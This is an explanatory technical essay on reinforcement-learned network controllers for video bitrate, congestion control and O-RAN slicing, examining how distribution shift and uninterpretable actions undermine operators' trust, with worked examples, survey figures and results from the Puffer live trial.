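# Distribution shift and uninterpretable actions as sources of distrust in learned network controllers

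## Learned network controllers and why operators hesitate to use them

A learned network controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, that repeatedly observes a computer network and chooses a control action. It might choose the picture quality at which a video player fetches the next few seconds of a film, the rate at which a server sends data, or the share of a mobile network's radio capacity that one service receives. Engineers have traditionally written rules for these decisions by hand. Trained models often beat those rules in tests, but the companies that run networks have reason to be wary of them, because conditions may arise that a model's training never included, and because engineers usually cannot work out why a model made a particular choice.

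### The control loop

Most of these controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to learn a policy, the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. At each step t, the controller observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ, a number that grades the outcome. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Pensieve, a video-streaming controller (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017, *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*), uses γ = 0.99, so about a hundred future steps affect each choice.

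In outline, the training program runs the current policy, records the reward that followed each action, and compares it with an estimate of what the policy would have earned on average from the same state. It then adjusts the network's weights so that actions that beat the average become more likely and the others less likely. Enough rounds of this can produce a very good policy, but they don't produce a reason for any of its actions.

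Trial and error on real customers would be slow, and the early errors would be severe. Developers therefore usually train controllers in a simulator, which only calculates what a network would do, or in an emulator, which passes real packets over an artificial link. Pensieve's simulator replays traces, which are recordings of how a connection's capacity varied over time. For each piece of video, it uses the trace to calculate the download time, subtracts that time from the player's buffer of downloaded video, records a stall if the buffer runs out first, and then adds the new piece. It simulates 100 hours of viewing in ten minutes. After training, developers typically freeze the weights, so the deployed policy still observes and acts but no longer learns.

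### Three tasks

Streaming services cut a video into chunks of a few seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. Adaptive bitrate (ABR) control chooses the bitrate of each next chunk. If the bitrate is too high, the player's buffer (the video it has downloaded but not yet played) empties and the picture freezes, while a bitrate that is too low gives the viewer a worse picture than the network could have carried. Pensieve observes the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at every available bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate it chose. Its action is the next bitrate.

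The reward is a quality-of-experience (QoE) score. In its linear form, for a video of N chunks, it is

QoE = Σ Rₙ − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n in megabits per second, Tₙ is the stall time in seconds that its download caused, and μ is the weight on stalls. Mao and colleagues set μ to 4.3. The top bitrate of their test video was also 4.3 Mbps, so one second of frozen picture cancels the credit for one chunk at the best quality. Suppose a player fetches three chunks at 1.85, 2.85 and 2.85 Mbps and stalls for half a second. It scores 7.55 − 2.15 − 1.00 = 4.40. Had it stayed at 1.85 Mbps throughout and never stalled, it would have scored 5.55. Other scores reward other behaviour, and the same training method produced a separate policy for each one the team tried, including one that strongly favours high definition. Across these tests, most of them on replayed traces,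 Pensieve's average QoE was 12 to 25% above that of the best existing scheme.

A simple alternative to learned control is buffer-based control, which chooses the bitrate from the amount of video in the player's buffer and ignores network capacity. Huang, Johari and colleagues (2014) at Stanford and Netflix argued for it in *Using the Buffer to Avoid Rebuffers*. In experiments on Netflix users, it cut stalls by 20% at the same video rate. The version compared with Pensieve aims to keep at least five seconds of video in the buffer and picks the highest bitrate once the buffer passes fifteen seconds. An engineer can keep the whole policy in mind, which is a large part of its appeal.

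Congestion control decides how fast a sender puts data into the network. The sender has no direct measure of the path's capacity or of how many others share it, only the acknowledgements that come back from the receiver. Cubic, the default on Linux, slows down whenever a packet goes missing. BBR estimates the path's capacity and delay and sets its rate to match. No hand-written scheme does well everywhere. In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) counted how often each of seven schemes came first or within 10% of first. Vegas, an older scheme that reacts to delay, did so in 39% of the scenarios where it had the link to itself and in 0.6% of those where it had to share with Cubic. Cubic's figures were 17% and 67%.

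*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Aurora, the simplest of the learned alternatives. Its policy adjusts the sending rate at the start of each short time interval. The policy's input is a short history of how fast latency is rising, the current latency relative to the lowest seen on the connection, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. A positive output aₜ multiplies the old rate by 1 + 0.025aₜ, and a negative one divides it by 1 − 0.025aₜ. The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. On a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random, Cubic treated every loss as congestion and left capacity unused, while Aurora kept the link nearly full.

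Two later designs rely more on existing congestion control schemes. Orca keeps a classical rule, which raises the sending rate steadily and cuts it sharply at signs of congestion, and adds a learned component that uses traffic statistics to adjust the congestion window, the amount of unacknowledged data a sender may have outstanding. Sage, by Yen and colleagues, also sets the window using statistics on delay, throughput and loss, but it learns from recorded runs of existing schemes such as Cubic and Vegas rather than by its own trial and error. The recordings include both good and bad decisions, and Sage is designed to outperform all of the schemes it learns from.

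The third task is dividing radio capacity in a mobile network. An open radio access network (O-RAN) is an architecture in which separate software applications can control radio resources. An operator can divide such a network into slices, each serving one kind of traffic. Nagib's thesis, *A Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Slicing*, gives the example of ultra-high-definition video, which needs a lot of data, alongside extended reality, which cannot tolerate delay. A slicing controller observes each slice's demand and performance against its targets, then chooses how much radio capacity each slice gets. A poor choice can break a service agreement with a paying customer, which is more serious than the few seconds of bad video that a poor choice by Pensieve causes one viewer.

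### Unfamiliar conditions and unreadable actions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a controller is trained in and those it is used in. An input or situation is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training conditions but does not guarantee a minimum reward under any others.

A learned controller may work well outside its training conditions, but nothing guarantees that it will. Aurora trained on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, yet Jay and colleagues found that it used links of up to 128 Mbps almost fully. They had chosen ratios and rates of change as its inputs because these mean much the same on fast and slow links. Aurora performed poorly at a latency of 1 millisecond, below its training range of 50 to 500 milliseconds, because real packet processing adds about a millisecond of noise that the simulator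 lacked. A worse problem arises when Aurora shares a link, since it trained as the only sender and its reward contains no term for other senders' traffic. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) reported in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, an experimental comparison from the University of Sussex, that Aurora fills the link and crowds out competing senders.

An uninterpretable action is a choice whose reason a human operator cannot recover from the controller's inputs and weights. Network size is not the main cause, since Aurora's network has only two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, and an engineer still cannot tell from its weights why it slowed down at a given moment. A controller's designers have no special access to these reasons either. Orca's creators credited its fairness to its classical rule and to a term in its reward, but when Mazilu and colleagues ran two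 Orca flows over one link with a moderate buffer, one flow consistently got more than twice the throughput of the other. The creators' explanation was plausible, but no one could have confirmed or refuted it by inspecting the policy.

Distribution shift and uninterpretable actions are each manageable alone. Engineers can follow a hand-written rule line by line to see what it will do in unfamiliar conditions, and they can rely on an unreadable policy's test record while conditions stay familiar. But when an unreadable policy runs in unfamiliar conditions, its test record no longer applies and engineers can't trace how it chooses its actions. They then can't tell whether an odd action is a mistake or a clever response that no person would have thought of.

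Pensieve shows how a clever action can look like a mistake. In one session on a slow mobile connection, the version trained to favour high definition began by requesting the lowest available bitrate, 300 kbps, while its buffer grew. It then jumped to 1,850 kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. Starting low improved its score under the metric in use. But an engineer watching only the opening would have seen the player fetch the worst available picture despite having plenty of video buffered, which a broken controller could also do.

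The Sussex experiments offer a more telling comparison because both a learned scheme and a hand-written one had fairness problems. With very large buffers, the third version of BBR divided a link unfairly between two flows. By examining individual runs, the researchers found that if the second flow started just after a particular phase of the first, it left its start-up stage too early, with too low an estimate of the available bandwidth. With very small buffers, Sage was also less fair in several tests, but the researchers could say only that the likely cause was a buffer size outside its training range. BBR's readability did not make it behave better than Sage, but it allowed the researchers to trace a bad result to a known bug, with a place in the code where someone could start to fix it.

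### What operators have said

Research papers tend to treat operators' distrust as common knowledge. Patel, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, wrote that operators are "often reluctant to deploy" learned controllers because they are hard to interpret, debug and trust. They supported this by citing Metis, an earlier research system that converts controllers into decision trees, and reported no survey of their own. Gupta, Durairajan and Willinger, introducing the *Special Issue on The ACM SIGMETRICS Workshop on Measurements for Self-Driving Networks*, judged that many machine-learning tools for networks are not ready for production and typically lack generalisability, trustworthiness or safety assurances. The speakers at that 2023 workshop came from eleven universities.

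These are specialists' opinions about whether the tools deserve trust, and the evidence on Aurora suggests that they are often right. Whether operators actually distrust the tools is a separate question, because people can trust a bad controller or refuse a good one for reasons unrelated to its behaviour.

Surveys come closer to answering the second question, though the available ones cover AI in network operations generally, not the kind of controllers described above. *AIOps Network Operator Survey* (Brown, 2025) reports answers from 84 people at network operators. Two software vendors, Amdocs and RADCOM, commissioned it and helped write the questionnaire. When asked for the biggest obstacle to using AI in monitoring and repair, 37% named the difficulty of integrating it with existing systems. Another 24% named accuracy, explainability and trust, but the questionnaire combined these into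 a single answer, so the result doesn't show how many were concerned about decisions they couldn't interpret.

The same survey also found that 64% of respondents were unlikely to deploy closed-loop automation, in which the system acts without waiting for a person, or planned to do so only in two to three years. This is weaker evidence of reluctance than it seems, because more than 74% expected to deploy AI agents within two years in every category listed, including closed-loop automation, so over half of the 64% must have been among them. Ekbatani (2025), a product marketing manager at Amdocs, nonetheless went further than this result in *Architecting Autonomous Telco Networks*, writing that the roadblock is trust and not technology, although respondents ranked integration first both times the survey asked about obstacles.

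*A Path Toward Trusting Agentic NetOps* (2026), a summary by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reports on a larger survey, of 458 IT professionals in ordinary companies. Only 31% completely trusted the AI tools that their organisations used for network management, though the rest may have trusted them to some degree. Many of those who did trust their tools knew that the tools often made mistakes. When EMA asked how vendors could earn trust, half the respondents wanted each conclusion tied to the data behind it and 45% wanted a way to redo the work by hand, which suggests that they tolerate errors they can catch.

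Telecom operators appear to rely more on human oversight and simulation than on explainable AI. Among the methods that Brown's respondents used to build trust, the most common was a gradual increase in automation under human oversight (58%), followed by testing the AI's changes on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before applying them (55%). Explainable-AI techniques and an automated watchdog came last, at 27 to 30%. A digital twin may not catch every problem, however, since one of Aurora's failures came from a simulator that left something out.

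The best evidence comes from organisations that have deployed a learned controller. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook trained a neural adaptive bitrate (ABR) policy but chose not to deploy the neural network itself. Engineers noticed that its decisions were close to linear in the predicted bandwidth x and the buffer level o. They fitted a target bitrate of the form ax + bo + c and had the player choose the highest available bitrate below the target. The stated reasons were "ease of understanding and maintenance" and safety. In simulation, replacing the network with this formula raised the average stall rate by 0.8% and the 95th-percentile stall rate by 8.9%.

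In a week-long trial of more than 30 million sessions, the linear rule still delivered a 1.6% higher average bitrate than Facebook's existing algorithm and 0.4% fewer stalls. One comparison is live and the other simulated, so the figures cannot be subtracted directly, but the company evidently gave up an improvement in stalls at least comparable to the one it kept in order to have a policy its engineers could read. This option existed only because the learned policy happened to be nearly linear, and the team expected that richer inputs would require a neural network in the player itself.

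Another approach, used in Wi-Fi, is to seek engineers' trust through long trials. *From Design to Deployment of Zero-touch Deep Reinforcement Learning WLANs* (2022) treats that trust as a condition for letting a learned controller run unattended on thousands of customers' networks. On a campus network in Nanjing, the team compared the load on each access point under the learned controller and under another algorithm, matching the time of day and the day of the week. The paper recommends proceeding in steps, with hand-written rules in reserve and a way to return to human control. These measures don't explain the controller's individual actions, so operators have to rely on its record, and how far they can trust that record depends on the range of conditions it covers.

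Reserves of that kind also change what operators are asked to trust. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that trustworthiness is a property of the complete control system, including the operator's policies and any other automated components, and not of the model alone. On that view, an operator could reasonably run a learned policy it would never trust by itself, provided another part of the system catches the policy's errors in time.

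*A Trustworthy Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Slicing*, Nagib's thesis on O-RAN, identifies safety and generalisation, the ability to cope with distribution shift, as challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of real networks. To improve generalisation, the framework reuses existing policies in new network scenarios and distils them, so that a new policy learns partly by imitating an old one. It handles constraints through a reward that reflects each slice's latency requirement and a second model that estimates the latency an action would cause. Operators can read that estimate alongside each action, but it does not explain why the controller chose the action. For uncertain and extreme conditions, the framework forecasts demand and selects among policies trained in advance. Nagib reports lower latency and better compliance with service agreements in simulations driven by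 traces from real networks.

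## How deployment conditions come to differ from training conditions

A learned controller acts on its history, meaning the states it has observed, the actions it has taken and the rewards that followed. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) defines distribution shift as a difference between the probability distribution of histories in training, P, and the distribution after deployment, Q. A controller trained on histories from P must then act well on histories from Q.

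The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that P and Q are the same. If engineers test a fixed policy on n independent sessions drawn from P, its average score will probably be close to its true average under P, with a likely error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A million more sessions from P would sharpen that estimate and give no information about Q. A weaker statement does survive a shift. If every session's score lies between a and b, then

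|average under P − average under Q| ≤ (b − a) × d(P, Q)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. With d = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most a tenth of the range of scores. This is little comfort in practice, because nobody knows d before deployment, and the range is very wide when a single stall can last many seconds.

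It helps to separate what the controller chooses from what it does not. Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PLUME*, use the word "inputs" for outside conditions such as a link's capacity or other people's traffic. If zₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the history so far, each step of a history has the probability

π(aₜ | hₜ) × p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, zₜ₊₁)

These factors describe, in order, how the policy chooses actions, how inputs evolve, and how the network responds. A change in any of them changes the distribution of histories.

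### Sources of shift

Simulators misrepresent the network's response when they omit features of real networks, such as the processing noise behind Aurora's trouble at very low latency. Recorded data reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing*, Nagib, Abou-zeid and Hassanein (2023) propose training slicing controllers on an operator's own logs, but they acknowledge that logs do not cover every combination of state and action. If the operator gave video half the capacity at a busy moment, the log contains the delay that followed, but the simulator has to estimate the delay that a quarter of the capacity would have caused.

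A simulator can also model the right factors over too narrow a range. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a congestion controller in simulation and then ran it on real internet paths. On one path it did worse than the hand-written schemes, and the team attributed this to a queue deeper than any in training.

Some input conditions, such as slow connections, are rare in training data. Puffer, a research service that streams live television, publishes session recordings that researchers use as training traces. Patel and colleagues found that in April and May 2021 fewer than 6.5% of its sessions had an average throughput below the average bitrate of the best-quality video. A policy trained on such data can score well on average while handling slow connections badly, even if deployment has the same mix of conditions and there is strictly no shift. Viewers whose connections are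 always slow would then get poor service every time they watch. If the service expands into a region with poor coverage, most of its new viewers will have slow connections, and the deployment mix will differ from the training mix.

Conditions also change after training ends. Rotman and colleagues list routing changes, network failures and the arrival or departure of traffic sources, but did not measure how much each matters. In O-RAN, an operator may add a slice, which changes the load, the controller's inputs and its available actions. Retraining on recent data can help a controller keep up with such changes. But Xia and colleagues point out that it is hard to detect precisely when a change calls for retraining, and that updating a kernel module or a video player is not always practical.

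New competing traffic can break an assumption of trace-driven training, expressed in the formula above, that the next input depends on the last input but not on the controller's action. This assumption is reasonable for a fading radio signal but wrong for a link shared with other senders, which speed up or slow down in response to the controller. A replayed trace shows them behaving as they did when it was recorded, whatever the controller does. Aurora is the extreme case because it was trained with no competing traffic.

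A mismatch in the reward leaves the network as it was and changes what counts as success. Nagib and colleagues score each slicing decision as

R = Σ wₛ / (1 + exp(cₛ(lₛ − mₛ)))

where, for slice s, wₛ is its priority, lₛ its average delay, mₛ the acceptable delay and cₛ the steepness of the penalty. Each slice contributes nearly its full weight when its delay is well under the limit and almost nothing when the delay is well over. The weights are 0.7 for virtual-reality gaming, 0.2 for video and 0.1 for voice calls. A policy that serves gaming and video well and lets voice calls fail would score about 0.9 out of 1. If the operator then decided that voice mattered most and swapped its weight with gaming's, the same behaviour would score 0.3, with no change in the traffic at all.

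Rewards can also be wrong from the start. Pensieve's reward counts megabits per second, but some scenes need far more than others to look equally good. Patel and colleagues instead reward their video controller, Gelato, for structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of how closely the delivered picture matches the original.

The controller's own actions are the remaining source of shift. A policy near the end of training makes few serious errors, so it rarely visits the states they lead to. After deployment, one bad choice can put the controller in such a state, where its next choice is less reliable.

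### A worked example

Suppose a video player fetches 4-second segments and has 6 seconds of video in its buffer. It fetched the last segment at 2.85 Mbps, and its throughput readings now show that capacity has dropped to 1 Mbps. Another segment at 2.85 Mbps contains 2.85 × 4 = 11.4 megabits and takes 11.4 seconds to arrive. The buffer empties after 6 seconds and the picture freezes for the other 5.4. With Pensieve's stall weight of 4.3 and no bitrate change to penalise, the segment scores 2.85 − 4.3 × 5.4 = −20.37. At 0.75 Mbps, the player would fetch 3 megabits in 3 seconds without a stall. After a penalty of 2.10 for the bitrate change, that segment would score 0.75 − 2.10 = −1.35.

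Suppose that capacity in the training traces never fell below 3 Mbps. On those traces, repeating 2.85 Mbps takes at most 3.8 seconds and scores +2.85, while dropping to 0.75 Mbps scores the same −1.35 as before. Training would have taught the policy to hold its bitrate here, which was correct for those traces. When a reading of 1 Mbps appears in deployment, the neural network still outputs a bitrate, but its response to such a reading was never trained, so it may hold or drop its bitrate.

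If the policy chooses 2.85 Mbps again, the result is worse. The buffer now contains only the 4 seconds that just arrived, so the next stall lasts 7.4 seconds and the segment scores −28.97. If the player had dropped to 0.75 Mbps, its buffer would have grown to 7 seconds, and each further segment at that rate would score +0.75.

### What broader training can fix

This player could be trained on slow links too, but policies can be harder to train well on more varied conditions. Xia and colleagues trained policies for video streaming, congestion control and load balancing (assigning jobs to servers) on three progressively wider ranges of simulated conditions, and tested them on fresh conditions from the same ranges. The policies' advantage over hand-written rules shrank as the range widened. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the small number of environments, typically 20 to 50, sampled for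 each training update. When the range is wide, consecutive batches may differ greatly, and successive updates then push the policy in different directions.

Their training method, Genet, selects environments more carefully. It is a form of curriculum learning, which controls the order in which a model meets its training examples. For a set of network settings p, such as a range of capacities and a queue length, Genet calculates

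Gap(p) = R(rule, p) − R(policy, p)

where R is the average reward over ten environments generated from p. A large gap means that a hand-written rule does much better than the policy there, so better behaviour is evidently possible. After every ten training iterations, Genet looks for the settings with the largest gap, using Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding a maximum in few trials. It then draws 30% of its training environments from those settings, and goes through this cycle nine times.

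Comparing a learned controller with a rule-based one matters because some conditions are hard for every controller. In one test, a partly trained video policy fell furthest short of the theoretical best on links whose capacity changed every two seconds or less. Further training on those links barely helped, and it made the policy worse on links that changed every 4 to 15 seconds. Training on the slower-changing links improved the policy's results on both kinds of link.

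On new simulated conditions from the full training range, Genet beat ordinary training by 8 to 25% for video, 14 to 24% for congestion control and 15% for load balancing. The conditions it neglects depend on the rule it compares the policy with. Cubic does badly on links that lose packets at random, so a policy is rarely worse than Cubic there. If Genet used Cubic for comparison, it would seldom select such links for training, even if the policy had much to gain from them. Other failures would occur with any training data. Aurora has to gather about 10 to 50 acknowledgements before each decision, while Cubic can react to every one, so Aurora cannot respond as quickly as Cubic to a sudden fall in capacity.

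Plume, the method of Patel and colleagues, deals with rare traces by changing how often training replays them. It calculates statistical features of each trace and uses the most informative ones to cluster the traces. In the simpler of its two versions, a trace's sampling weight is the inverse of its cluster's share of the dataset. If slow connections make up 5% of the traces and fast ones 95%, the weights are 20 and about 1.05, so each group supplies half of the training sessions. The adaptive version adjusts the weights throughout training to favour clusters where the policy's returns are low or hard to predict.

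An older technique, prioritised experience replay, stores the controller's past steps and trains more often on those the model predicted badly. It cannot add slow sessions that the controller never played, and it brought no significant improvement in the team's comparison. Drawing half of the sessions from traces below 0.98 Mbps did better, both on slow traces and overall.

In a year of live streaming on Puffer, Gelato stalled 75% less than an earlier controller called CausalSim when trained with Plume, and 45% less when trained with ordinary random sampling. This implies that Plume removed about 55% of the stalls that remained with random sampling. The two versions improved picture quality by almost the same amount, 0.28 and 0.27 decibels, so nearly all of that improvement came from the new controller design.

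Plume can only reweight recorded traces, so a condition that was never recorded has no cluster to reweight. Patel and colleagues also state that their method does not address differences between a simulator and the real network.

Policy transfer is meant for controllers that have to learn on a live network after conditions have changed. Nagib and colleagues simulated three network slices and a controller that redivided capacity among them every 100 milliseconds. The new policy started from random weights, and an expert policy trained earlier guided its first 3,000 decisions, or five minutes of network time. In one variant, policy reuse, the controller often took the expert policy's action. In another, distillation, it often took the available action nearest the midpoint between the expert policy's action and the new policy's.

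Policy reuse worked nearly as well as the best method when the expert had trained on similar traffic. On different traffic, it had almost the worst start of any method and low rewards for much of the run, because the expert's allocations suited other conditions. Distillation started much better on this traffic but settled at a lower reward than it could have reached. The team's hybrid method switches between the two at random. Compared with reuse, it improved the average initial reward by at least 7.7% and the share of runs that converged by at least 20.7%, and it cut reward variance by at least 64.6%.

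These figures come from the best 64 runs of each method, which the team selected by average reward after trying many settings. An operator facing new traffic gets one run and has to choose the settings beforehand. The hybrid also has an extra parameter, for which the team tried five values, so its best 64 runs probably came from a larger pool. The experiments also start with an expert already chosen, and choosing one is the hard part because an expert's value depends on how closely its old traffic resembles the new.

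Another way to seek breadth is to start from a large pre-trained model. *NetRL* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds controllers from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, and gives it a written description of the task along with numerical measurements. For video, the model first imitates an existing scheme's decisions, then improves by trial and error in simulation, comparing several possible futures for each action. On broadband traces kept out of training, it reached an average QoE of 0.89, against 0.72 for BOLA, a hand-written rule. The same design with random initial weights reached only 0.67, so the pre-training evidently helped.

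The team then froze the policy and tested it on two sets of synthetic traces, which the paper describes only as coming from more challenging distributions. NetRL scored 0.53 and 0.68 and still beat the alternatives. BOLA fell to 0.42 and 0.56, which Peng and colleagues attribute to its fixed rules. But the two controllers lost similar proportions of their scores, with drops of 40% and 24% for NetRL and 42% and 22% for BOLA. The best achievable score may simply have been lower on the harder traces. To settle this, we would need to know each controller's regret, the gap between the best achievable score on those traces and its own score, but the paper does not report regret for this test.

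### Whether unseen traces come from a different distribution

Calling a trace "unseen" means only that it was absent from training. In the main video tests of Plume and NetRL, the unseen traces came from the same source as the training traces. Patel and colleagues selected about 55,000 Puffer traces from two months of streaming, trained on 40,000 and tested on the rest. Peng and colleagues divided a collection of US broadband traces into 235 for training, 150 for validation and 100 for testing. Genet's gains of 8 to 25% also come from conditions within its training range. Such tests can detect memorisation and estimate performance under P, but a controller could pass all of them and still fail badly under Q.

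Patel and colleagues also tested a change in the mix of traces, using a simplified video simulation in which each trace is slow or fast and steady or variable. When training used mostly fast traces and testing mostly slow ones, the adaptive version of Plume beat random sampling. It scored similarly on slow traces whichever mix it trained on. This is useful for a service whose audience changes, but every kind of trace in the test also appeared in training.

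Plume's congestion-control test used a wider range of links than its training did. Training links carried 100 to 500 packets per second with latencies of 50 to 300 milliseconds, while test links carried 50 to 1,000 packets per second with latencies of 25 to 500 milliseconds. If throughput and latency varied independently, roughly 70% of the test links were outside the training range on at least one measure. Plume improved the results, but they were combined into a single score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from links outside the training range.

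Recordings from a different network are a harder test, and controllers trained in the ordinary way often fail it. Xia and colleagues trained a congestion controller on simulated links with the same ranges as Aurora's. It did well against BBR on new links from those ranges but much worse than BBR on recorded cellular and Ethernet traces. Training on recordings did not solve the problem, because a policy trained on either the cellular or the Ethernet traces did worse than BBR on the other set. Video controllers have the same weakness. Rotman's *Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks* describes a version of Pensieve that was trained on Belgian traces and did worse than random choice on Norwegian ones.

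After training only on simulated links, Genet's policies for video and congestion control scored higher on recorded traces than policies trained in the ordinary way on the same simulated range. This is good evidence that broader training helps with a real shift in inputs. But the recordings supplied only the capacity of each link, while queue lengths and other settings came from the simulator's usual ranges. These tests therefore could not have included a queue as deep as the one Genet's congestion controller later met on a real path.

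## Live trials of learned video-streaming controllers

A live trial runs controllers on real viewers' connections, so it includes whatever the traces and simulators leave out. The most informative trials in video streaming were on Puffer, a website that Stanford researchers built to stream six broadcast television channels free to viewers in the United States. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) used Puffer to compare five ways of choosing the bitrate.

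### The Puffer trial

Puffer assigned each viewing session at random to one of the five schemes, which gave every scheme a similar mix of connections. Viewers did not know which scheme they had, so their expectations could not influence how long they watched. The main analysis covers about eight months of 2019 and includes 637,189 streams, each a continuous viewing of one channel. Together the streams last 13.1 years.

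Two of the five schemes were familiar competitors, Pensieve and the buffer-based control of Huang and colleagues (labeled BBA in the trial). Two others used model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts the connection's throughput, predicts how different sequences of upcoming chunks would affect the buffer, and picks the sequence with the best predicted score. MPC-HM uses the harmonic mean of the last five throughput readings as its forecast, and RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious variant. The fifth scheme, the team's own Fugu, keeps the MPC planner but replaces the throughput forecast with a neural network.

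The stall ratio is the share of viewing time when the video is stopped, waiting for data. Picture quality is measured as structural similarity (SSIM) in decibels, where higher is better.

| Scheme | Learned part | Stall ratio | Mean picture quality | Variation in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Forecast of download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC-HM | None | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
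| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | Choice of bitrate | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | None | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

In the live trial, Pensieve did not clearly beat BBA, although it had come out ahead in its creators' own tests. Its stall ratio was slightly lower (0.17% against 0.19%), but the 95% confidence intervals extended 13 to 21% either side of each scheme's figure, so the difference is not conclusive. Its picture quality was 0.30 decibels lower.

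Careless installation probably doesn't explain Pensieve's result. The Stanford team asked Pensieve's creators for advice, trained six models with different settings, and deployed the one that performed best over a few real networks. A more plausible explanation is that Pensieve maximises bitrate, while the other four schemes used the SSIM of every available version of each chunk. Yan and colleagues concede that a version of Pensieve with the same information might do better. But BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, so the difference in goals can't fully explain the result.

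Only 4% of the streams stalled, and connections averaging under 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls. An average over all viewers therefore mostly reflects viewers for whom nearly any scheme would have worked.

Only Fugu beat BBA on both stalls and picture quality, with about a third less stalling and a slightly better picture. RobustMPC-HM stalled about as rarely as Fugu, but its picture was much worse. People assigned to Fugu also stayed on the site 5 to 9% longer on average. That difference came entirely from sessions longer than three hours, and the team could not explain it.

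### What Fugu learns

Pensieve's neural network chooses the bitrate, while Fugu's only predicts how long a chunk of a given size would take to arrive, and a conventional planning program then makes the choice. Fugu's network takes as input the size of the proposed chunk, the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, and statistics from TCP, the protocol that delivers the data, such as the round-trip time and the number of packets in flight. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to over 9.75 seconds.

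The planner scores a chunk much as Pensieve's reward does, with picture quality in place of bitrate:

score = Q − |Q − Q′| − 100 × max(T − B, 0)

where Q is the chunk's quality in decibels, Q′ the quality of the chunk before it, T the download time and B the seconds of video in the buffer. Since T is uncertain, the planner weights each possible value by its predicted probability. It looks for the best plan for the next five chunks, about ten seconds of video, sends the first of them and then plans again.

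Suppose the buffer holds 3 seconds of video and a larger version of the next chunk would look 1 decibel better. The network predicts a 95% chance that the larger version will arrive in 1 second and a 5% chance that it will take 5 seconds. A planner that used only the most likely time would predict no stall and send the larger version. Fugu's planner calculates an expected stall of 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 seconds, which subtracts 10 points from the larger version's score, far more than the extra decibel adds, so it would send a smaller version if one carried no such risk.

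Putting a learned forecast into a conventional planner is evidently not enough to make a good controller, because live tests showed that the forecasting model's design matters a lot. When Yan and colleagues made the neural network output a single best guess instead of probabilities, the stall ratio was five times as high. The difference is very large, but it comes from only 39 stream-days of data. When they replaced the neural network with a linear model, video stalled 2.5 times as much, over 448 stream-days.

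Because the network only makes forecasts, the server can check them within seconds. If the network predicts that a chunk will take one second to arrive and it takes four, the server records the error. The network can therefore be trained by supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers, and those examples can come from sessions run by any scheme on the site. Logs don't contain correct answers for Pensieve's choices, because they don't show what would have happened at other bitrates.

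Because Fugu separates forecasting from planning, an operator can partly trace an odd action. An engineer can check whether a poor bitrate choice came from a wrong forecast or from badly set weights in the planner, and can measure forecasting errors before they add up to a stall. But it is still hard to tell from the neural network's parameters why it made a particular forecast.

### Testing distribution shift as the explanation

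Further tests by Yan and colleagues help show how far distribution shift explains the results. They trained a version of Fugu in an emulator, where real browsers played a ten-minute clip over links that followed recorded US broadband traces. In early 2019, they gave it to live viewers alongside the version trained on Puffer's own data. The emulator-trained version, whose performance the team called "horrible", did far worse than the Puffer-trained version and worse than every other scheme.

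This is strong evidence that distribution shift can ruin a controller's performance, since the two versions had the same design but different sources of training data. It does not show which difference between the emulated and real networks caused the failure. The speeds in the recorded traces were distributed very differently from those of Puffer's connections. The emulator also added the same 40-millisecond delay to every link and had no competing traffic, unlike a real path. Fugu takes round-trip times as input, so unfamiliar delays could have impaired its decisions even at familiar speeds.

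The emulator also predicted the other schemes' live performance poorly. In emulation, Pensieve stalled least and MPC-HM had the best picture quality, but neither ranked first on that measure in the main live trial. Imitating real paths more closely only partly solves the problem. In *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, Yan (2020) describes emulators tuned to match particular network paths, but their throughput and delay still differed from those of the real paths by 17% on average.

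Newer work still relies on this kind of test. *ReForge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model keeps revising a readable bitrate rule after deployment, with an acceptance test for each revision. Its rules controlled an unmodified browser player over links throttled to follow 27 traces. They reached a mean QoE of 2.519, against 2.309 for RobustMPC and 1.856 for Pensieve, the same ranking as in simulation. This agreement supports the accuracy of the simulated player, but it is weak evidence about live networks, because the Puffer team's emulator also combined real browsers with replayed traces, and its rankings did not match those from live trials.

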